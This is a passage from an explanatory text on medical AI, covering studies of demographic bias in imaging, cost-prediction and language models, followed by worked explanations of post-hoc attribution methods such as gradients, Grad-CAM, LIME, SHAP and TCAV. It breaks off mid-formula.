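In most of the data, the groups that received more false reassurance also had fewer false alarms. The networks were therefore not simply less accurate for these groups, but leaned towards calling them healthy. One possible reason is that disease is less common in some of them. In an invented example, a model reads X-rays from 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients:

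| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 | 600 |
| Diseased patients the model clears | 30 (30%) | 90 (15%) |
| Healthy patients the model clears | 850 of 900 | 300 of 400 |
| Share of cleared patients who have disease | 3.4% | 23% |

A young patient with disease is twice as likely as an old one to get a false all-clear, but among patients who get an all-clear, the young are much less likely to be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their data, where women and younger people given an all-clear were less likely to be ill than men and older people given one. They still want underdiagnosis rates to be equal across groups, because a low rate of disease in a group does not help the members who are ill and go untreated.

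The true gaps may be larger than these results indicate. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, so a disease the radiologist overlooked was labelled absent. If radiologists overlook more disease in Black patients, a network that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct.

### A label that stands in badly for need

The clearest example of a bad label comes from a commercial program that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care (such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments). *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, with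 averages of 4.8 and 3.8.

The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per white patient, so the predicted costs understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to lower trust in doctors and discrimination by them.

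The researchers simulated a corrected selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. With the chronic-conditions label, the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients.

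Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing this program's scores with measures of health it was not built to predict, including blood pressure and blood sugar. Someone could have read every step of its computation and found nothing wrong with it as a predictor of cost.

### Race in images where experts see no sign of it

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a scan. Radiologists have generally assumed that neither they nor a model could do this. The paper treats race as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside sets of chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms from the training hospital.

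The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, the diagnoses recorded for each X-ray reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build combined reached 0.65. A ninth of the image was usually enough for the networks, so the information was not confined to one place. When the team filtered out everything but fine detail, its own radiologists could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks trained on those pictures still recognised race.

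The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well to other institutions, and seemed to depend on confounders that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

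Gichoya and colleagues also write that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect racial groups differently. Their experiments tested whether networks can recognise race, not whether diagnostic networks rely on it.

### Fairness that does not travel

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, came closer to testing reliance. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no finding. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, sex and race from each network's internal representation, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. That rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

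Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. This suggests that the networks used demographic traits as shortcuts, but does not prove it. For instance, some training settings might strengthen the encoding and widen the gap independently.

Several training methods reduced the gaps between groups. One focuses on whichever group the network currently does worst on, and another is adversarial training that treats the demographic trait as the confounder. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the age groups, and these methods closed it with little change in AUC.

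The correction had a drawback, because the "no finding" networks with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that 30% of patients given a probability of 30% have it. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot in general have both equal error rates across groups and good calibration in each.

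The improvements also often failed to carry over to other data. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside collections and compared the fairness gaps there with those in Boston for 16 combinations of task and demographic trait. In five combinations, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was only weakly positive. In some others it was nearly perfect, reaching 0.98 for fluid and age.

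Moving a model to a different hospital can by itself create a gap in error rates between men and women. One network trained on Stanford images wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues then asked which network a developer should choose without data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait, networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. *Drop the shortcuts* similarly reports that randomly altering images during training made networks fairer and less able to detect race.

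### Language models and a patient's stated demographics

A language model often receives the patient's demographics in words, which makes it easier to test whether its advice depends on them. Researchers can change the demographics, keep every clinical detail the same and see whether the advice changes.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.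 All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

Some of these errors lead to unnecessary or inappropriate care. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes the patient to its risks, and an unwarranted psychiatric referral can divert attention from a physical illness. Counting only missed diagnoses would overlook both harms.

Other studies have found similar shifts, but not always in the same direction. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. The size and direction of the biases varied with the task and the model. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models for emergency triage handled missing data and unfamiliar patient populations better than conventional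 machine learning, but were still biased across combinations of sex and race. *Same child, different risk* (2026) reports demographic bias in how language models explain childhood obesity.

Bias does not appear in every case, however. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, repeatedly gave GPT-4 the same chest pain case, with and without demographic details, and its advice changed little. One case is far too few to show that a model is unbiased, so a test for bias needs many cases.

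### Signals that clinicians had missed

A model that uses a signal unfamiliar to clinicians can also help patients whom existing practice serves badly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study a network that Pierson and colleagues developed in 2021 to remedy a disparity in knee pain assessment.

Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints deteriorate, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the standard X-ray grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, misses a cause of pain inside the knee.

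The team trained a network on knee X-rays from 2,877 US patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Its main target was the patient's own pain score, not the radiologist's grade. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than that of other patients. The researchers then compared patients with the same severity, as measured by either the standard grade or the network's score:

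| Severity measure | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network might have identified which patients were Black and predicted more pain for them, in which case adjusting for its score would automatically shrink the racial gap in pain. The researchers showed that the score also predicted pain within each racial group, so it reflected more than race, but this does not establish how much of the 43% came from signs of disease.

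In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn directly that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for roughly a fifth of the pain gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologist's grade did. Networks trained on diverse groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The extra share may reflect signs of disease that are more common in Black patients, some use of race itself, or both.

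Doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients with worse grades. If they used the network's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees that could qualify for surgery would double from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these additional operations would relieve pain, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used. Both the grades and the network's score leave most of the variation in pain unexplained.

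The choice of label made this result possible. A network that copied radiologists' grades perfectly would also have missed whatever the grades miss, much as the cost-prediction program reproduced unequal spending.

Models can also detect information in the eye that specialists do not see. Gichoya and colleagues cite studies in which networks predicted sex, age, high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a man's retina from a woman's. High blood pressure and smoking affect blood vessels, so detecting either could help a doctor estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. But a model for an unrelated eye disease could use the same information as a shortcut, instead of relying on signs of the disease.

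Researchers can sometimes measure how a network's signals differ from a clinician's without knowing whether they are useful. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave 720 breast-screening examinations to ten radiologists and five networks. They applied nine levels of blur to the images, from none to severe. Blurring removes fine detail (high frequencies) and leaves the larger shapes. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a random level of blur, while the networks processed every version.

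For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring did not affect the radiologists' performance, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. The networks had therefore been using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. The radiologists had marked up to three suspicious regions in each examination. When the researchers blurred the image only inside or only outside those regions, they found that much of the detail the networks used lay outside them.

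Blurring made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting cancers that appear as microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium, but this did not establish whether they use the same features. Analysing microcalcifications and masses together would have hidden the difference in how radiologists and networks detect masses.

The fine detail might be an early change in the surrounding tissue or a trace of the imaging equipment, and the experiment cannot show which. When the researchers trained networks on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced the networks' ability to separate cancers from other cases, so they may not need the detail.

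### Clinicians' own disparities

A model's disagreement with clinicians is weaker evidence of error when clinicians treat some groups less well than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite studies in which doctors underdiagnosed women, Black patients and low-income patients. For example, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white patients. A model that agreed with doctors on every case would repeat these errors.

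Human review also did little to correct the biased scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, after doctors had considered the scores and other information, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the care programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Evidence of bias in individual doctors' decisions is less consistent. Goh and colleagues showed 50 doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actor was either a white man or a Black woman, and both read the same script. Before receiving any AI advice, doctors who saw the Black woman answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% among those who saw the white man. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. The doctors in Goh and colleagues'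 trial knew that a researcher was watching, which may have changed their behaviour.

A model can be less fair than the clinicians it assists. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared board-certified radiologists with a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. The model's performance varied more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did, and the gaps were largest for groups such as Black women. A hospital therefore needs to compare a model's errors with those of its own clinicians, using a standard independent of the clinicians' judgement, such as a biopsy, the later course of the disease or the patient's own account.

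### Telling a useful signal from a harmful one

Three questions help decide whether an unfamiliar signal is useful: is it stable across sites, does it have a causal link to the disease, and who is harmed by the errors?

| Signal | Stable across sites? | Causal link to the disease? | Who bears the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a hospital's metal letter | No | No | Patients whose hospital misleads the model |
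| Race in a chest X-ray | Largely | At most indirect for most diseases | Possibly Black patients, if a diagnostic model uses it |
| Cost as a measure of illness | Examined at one hospital | Partial, because illness raises costs | Black patients who miss out on extra care |
| Network's knee pain score | Yes, across five US sites | Plausible, but the feature is unknown | Unknown until doctors use it |
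| Fine detail around breast lesions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers can check whether a model's results hold across sites by leaving out one site at a time. Pierson's team trained the knee network at four recruitment sites and tested it at the fifth, repeating this for each site. Its score accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain on average, compared with 7% for the radiologist's grade. Consistent results don't rule out a shortcut, though, because networks can recognise race at many hospitals and doctors everywhere use chest drains.

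A causal link is harder to establish, because editing the suspected feature shows only whether the model uses it. Researchers also need evidence that the feature is part of the disease, or one of its causes or effects. This evidence can come from knowledge of disease mechanisms or from following patients over time. For example, the knee score predicted which patients would later be in severe pain, even after the researchers adjusted for current pain. This result makes a passing artefact less likely, but does not identify a cause.

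A demographic trait can itself pass this check. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which affects the risk of breast cancer, and argue that a model should rely on such a trait only as much as its causal effect justifies. Race may affect disease indirectly, through income or living conditions, and that relationship can change between places and over time.

Finding out which patients a model's errors harm requires separate rates of missed disease and false alarms for each group, including combinations such as older Black women. Calculating these rates requires hospitals to record demographic data, which is why Gichoya and colleagues want imaging collections to include self-reported race. Which rate matters more depends on how the model is used, because missed disease in triage can delay treatment, while a false alarm before surgery can lead to an unnecessary operation.

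Developers should try to remove a signal that is unstable and has no link to the disease. A stable signal with an unknown cause deserves investigation, even if clinicians do not recognise it. For the knee score, the next step would be a trial in which some surgeons see the score and others see only the standard grade. Researchers would compare patients' pain after treatment and report the results separately for each racial group.

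## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

Pierson's team could not identify which features of the knee their network had used to score pain. Researchers usually try to answer such questions with post-hoc explanations, which can be heatmaps, lists of scores, altered images or sets of past cases. Two displays can look alike even when they were computed to answer different questions.

### Gradients

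The simplest heatmap for an image classifier is a gradient map. If S(x) is the network's score for pneumonia on the image x, the map is

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

For each pixel, a gradient saliency map gives the rate at which the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software computes these rates with the same backward calculation used to adjust the weights during training, continued back to the pixels.

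Gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They altered a photograph too slightly for anyone to see, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Their remedy adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

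Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range generally worked well, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and they accept that the speckles might be a true picture of what the network uses, in which case smoothing hides it.

A gradient can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a network's score rises from 0 to 1 as a shadow grows to 1 cm², then stays at 1. For a shadow of 3 cm², slightly changing the size doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0, even though removing the shadow would lower the score to 0.

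Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by comparing the image x with a baseline x′, often an all-black image. It averages the gradient along a straight path between the two and multiplies by the total change in the feature i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 cm² gives 1, the whole effect of the shadow.

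When the baseline is a black image, a nearly black pixel in the patient's image gets a score near zero because it hardly differs from the baseline. Air looks black on a standard X-ray, so the dark area of a pneumothorax could be almost blank on the heatmap even if the network relied on it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces the smooth coloured patches that appear in many medical papers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. The calculation has two steps:

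αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Here y is the network's raw score for the disease, Aᵏ is feature map k, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value at row i and column j. Z is the number of positions in the map. The weight αₖ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in feature map k. The second line adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

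Suppose one feature map responds to shadows and another to the metal letter. The shadow map has a value of 4 at a spot low in the left lung and a weight of 0.5. The letter map has a value of 3 in the corner and a weight of 1. The heatmap value is then 4 × 0.5 = 2 in the lung and 3 × 1 = 3 in the corner. If the letter had counted against pneumonia, with a weight of −1, the corner would have got −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against the disease because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence for the chosen class.

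A Grad-CAM heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last convolutional layer is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of an image 224 pixels wide. Stretching this grid to the size of the X-ray gives the heatmap its smooth edges.

The software usually rescales the values before displaying them. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for the closely related CAM method as subtracting the lowest value, dividing by the range, and resizing. The strongest spot always ends up at 1, so weak evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence.

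### LIME

A gradient requires access to the inside of the network. LIME needs only its outputs, so it works on any model. It approximates the model near one patient with a much simpler model, called a local surrogate, and presents that as the explanation. For an X-ray, the procedure of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
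2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula, g, that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible, using only a few patches (ten in their image example).

The fitting step minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z and g(z) is the formula's prediction. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Each patch's coefficient in g becomes its score.

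Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. If the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even near this patient, no linear formula will describe it well, though users can measure how badly the formula fits. Patches also can't show every cue a model uses. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can convey. The contrast and sharpness cues that Zhang and colleagues found in COVID-19 collections are also properties of the whole image.

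Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray and fluid is lighter, so greying out a patch of lung may make it look diseased.

Each run draws different random copies, so the scores can change from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that the resulting uncertainty is too large to ignore.

### SHAP

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the score of feature i as

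φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs through every set of features that excludes i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that output when feature i also becomes known. The factorials turn the sum into an average over every order in which the features could become known.

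Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia from two features, fever and a marker on the X-ray that shows the technician used a portable scanner. The expected risk is 0.10 when neither feature is known, 0.20 when only the fever is known, 0.40 when only the marker is known, and 0.70 when both are known.

| Order | Added by fever | Added by marker |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then marker | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
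| Marker, then fever | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Fever's value is 0.20, but if nobody had recorded whether the patient had a fever, the estimate would be 0.40, which is 0.30 lower. Fever and the marker together raise the estimated risk by 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley rule splits this extra amount equally between them. A reader cannot tell from the two values alone that the features interact.

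Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that express a model's output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. LIME also produces a sum of scores, but with its usual weights it can violate these conditions.

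Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values with a LIME-style regression that gives the most weight to sets with almost none or almost all of the features. For images, the software usually hides pixels in groups.

### How a feature the model never reads can get a score

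Lundberg and Lee's conditions determine the formula but don't define what it means for a feature to be "known". Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the software has to fill in values for the unknown features. The two main ways to do this can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a minimal example that translates easily into medicine. In the medical version, a model outputs 1 if an X-ray carries the portable-scanner marker and 0 if it does not, and it uses no other information. Half the patients in the data have the marker, and exactly the same patients have lung consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or cells). The prediction to be explained is for a patient who has both.

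The conditional version fills in unknown features from patients who share the known ones. If only consolidation is known, all patients who share it have the marker, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version fills in unknown features from all patients. Half of them have the marker, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

| Known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
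| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marker | 1 | 1 |
| Consolidation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the marker** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Shapley value of consolidation** | 0.25 | 0 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. In the marginal version, consolidation adds nothing in either order.

Both calculations are correct. The conditional version measures how much learning a feature's value changes the output an observer should expect. Someone who hears that this patient has consolidation can infer the marker, and therefore the output. The marginal version measures how much the output changes when someone changes only that input, and changing the consolidation input has no effect on this model's output. A radiologist who saw a score of 0.25 for consolidation would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model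 had used that finding.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version explains an algorithm. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet the conditional version attributed part of the prediction to it because it correlates with the inputs. This could help check for bias, since a model that excludes race may still depend on proxies for it.

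Chen and colleagues also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did, because they spread credit among correlated genes instead of favouring the few that the model happened to use. This would help a biologist looking for genes to test. But Chen and colleagues agree that marginal values are better for most explanations, where the aim is to understand the model itself, as it is when a hospital checks a model for shortcuts.

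The marginal version has its own weakness, because it mixes features from different patients. In the X-ray example, it runs the model on consolidation without a marker, a combination that no patient in the data has. A complex model may behave erratically on such combinations, and this affects the attribution scores for real patients.

Users may not know which version of SHAP they are using. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider these attempts a mistake. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another and separates direct from indirect effects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches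 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of version as a source of controversy.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that feature scores from a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, do not reliably show how a model's output would change if a feature changed. It is therefore unsafe to infer, as many users do, that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that changing a feature with a score of zero would do nothing.

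The methods in this class are complete, meaning that a patient's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model. The marginal version of SHAP is linear in this sense, but the conditional version is not, because it gave consolidation a score of 0.25 in a model with no term for consolidation.

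Suppose a model's only input is temperature. Its output is 0.70 for a patient with a temperature of 39.0°C, and its average output over the baseline patients is 0.10. Completeness requires the input scores to add up to the difference, so temperature scores 0.60. Two models can share these values even if, near 39.0°C, predicted risk rises with temperature in one and falls in the other. Temperature scores 0.60 in both, so the score does not determine whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk.

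The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user looks at a feature's score and decides between two descriptions of how the model responds to that feature near the patient, for example "no response" and "some response". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. Under the theorem's assumptions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

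when each is measured on the model that is hardest to judge. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this sense the score is no better than a coin toss.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range under study. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the scores are informative for them.

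This worst-case result shows that a score alone guarantees nothing about a flexible model, but trained models might be easier to judge than the worst ones. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on non-medical data, however, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed about as well as guessing. The researchers also proved that for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

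The theorem does not rule out every use of SHAP. In the marginal version, a feature that the model never uses always scores zero, so a non-zero score, if calculated exactly, proves that the model uses the feature for some inputs, though not necessarily for inputs close to this patient's.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they depend only on what the model does at the patient's own values. They reliably describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, but a user may care about larger ones, such as removing a letter from the film.

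Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. About 20,000 runs would detect a response in more than 90% of cases without false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this would not work for a whole image. DeGrave and colleagues also tested a specific suspicion, with far fewer runs, by swapping the letters on COVID-19 X-rays.

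### Sets of features that guarantee the output

A formal abductive explanation is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. Suppose a model flags pneumonia when a patient has at least two of fever, cough and low oxygen. If a patient has all three, each pair is an abductive explanation.

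An algorithm can explain a model's output by finding a set of the patient's values that guarantees it. The algorithm starts with all the values and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, it checks whether any possible patient who matches the remaining values would get a different output. If no such patient exists, it leaves the value out; otherwise, it puts the value back. The order of the checks determines which explanation the algorithm finds.

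Sonna and Grastien (2026) used this approach in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* to compare models with clinical reasoning. They looked for "critical" combinations of findings, which are enough on their own for a clinician to diagnose the disease. For a patient with such a combination, they counted a model as aligned only if it diagnosed the disease and could not have done so from the other features alone.

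The study tested small neural networks and two kinds of linear model on public datasets. One contains measurements of cells from 569 breast tumours, and another contains records of 303 patients with suspected heart disease. The models classified every critical case correctly, but in the breast data even the best-aligned model met the standard in only about 14% of the critical cases. In the heart data, the models failed it in 6% to 14% of cases.

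These figures show little about clinical reasoning, because the critical combinations came from the training data and not from clinicians. The labels in the breast data also appear to be reversed. The dataset contains 357 benign and 212 malignant tumours, but Sonna and Grastien count 357 as positive, so their rule for diagnosing cancer probably picks out benign tumours. The computed guarantees would hold either way, because they cover what the model outputs, not whether it is medically right.

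The standard is also strict enough to fail a model that responds to the critical finding. If fever were the critical finding in the two-out-of-three example, the model would fail because cough and low oxygen are enough without it. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser rule that requires only one of the explanations to include the critical findings.

A guarantee must hold for every possible patient, so the method works only on small problems. The eight yes-or-no features in the breast analysis allow only 256 possible patients, but nobody could check every possible X-ray of 50,000 pixels. Some versions check only realistic patients, but their results are then ambiguous in the same way as Shapley values. If consolidation and the marker always appear together, consolidation alone "guarantees" the output of a model that uses only the marker.

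### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a patient's X-ray would have to change for the model's output to change. Adjusting the pixels in the direction of the gradient, the obvious way to make one, usually changes the output through scattered alterations that nobody can see.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The encoder E turns the X-ray x into a shorter list of numbers, z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the list back into an image. The method shifts the list and decodes the result:

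z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x_λ = D(z_λ)

Here f is the classifier's output, and λ sets the size and direction of the shift. A positive λ exaggerates the features the classifier responds to, and a negative λ removes them. Because the decoder has learned to produce X-rays, the change tends to look like anatomy. Cohen and colleagues join several such images into a short video, in which a heart might shrink as the predicted probability of an enlarged heart falls.

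The explanation can contain only what the decoder can produce. When the list was too short, small structures such as ribs disappeared, and a small metal letter might disappear too. Making it too long produced spotty changes that no longer resembled the disease. *ACAT* (2023) reports that the method sometimes fails to lower the probability and sets no limit on how far the new image may drift from the original. *ACAT* instead takes many small steps and penalises distance from the original.

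These images can suggest shortcuts. After viewing Cohen and colleagues' explanations, one radiologist suspected that a classifier was using the chest tube to predict pneumothorax. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which used a different image generator, found that a classifier associated chest disease with pacemakers and age. But several features usually change at once in a generated image, so researchers still have to edit each feature separately, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

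### Concepts and similar cases

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which scores a concept the user chooses. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, the concept might be microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels.

The user collects images with microaneurysms and images without them and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activity in one of the network's layers. The direction at right angles to the boundary, v, represents the concept. For each image x, the method computes

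S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activity for that image and h is the network's score for a grade of the disease. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "more microaneurysms" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of images of that grade for which this is so. If S(x) is positive for 70 of 100 images, the score is 0.70, whether the effect on each is large or negligible.

Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if the images are unrelated to a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different comparison images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 comparison sets for each concept.

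A concept direction in TCAV captures whatever the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes. If all the microaneurysm images came from one clinic's camera, the concept could partly represent the camera. TCAV also tests only concepts someone has thought of, so it can confirm a suspected shortcut but is unlikely to reveal an unexpected one.

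Other methods explain an output by showing past cases. The simplest is to retrieve the training images with the most similar embeddings, which shows what the model treats as alike. Influential-example methods, as Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, describe them, measure how much particular training examples affected an output. In principle, the influence of a training image t on the output for a patient x is

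f(x) − f₋ₜ(x)

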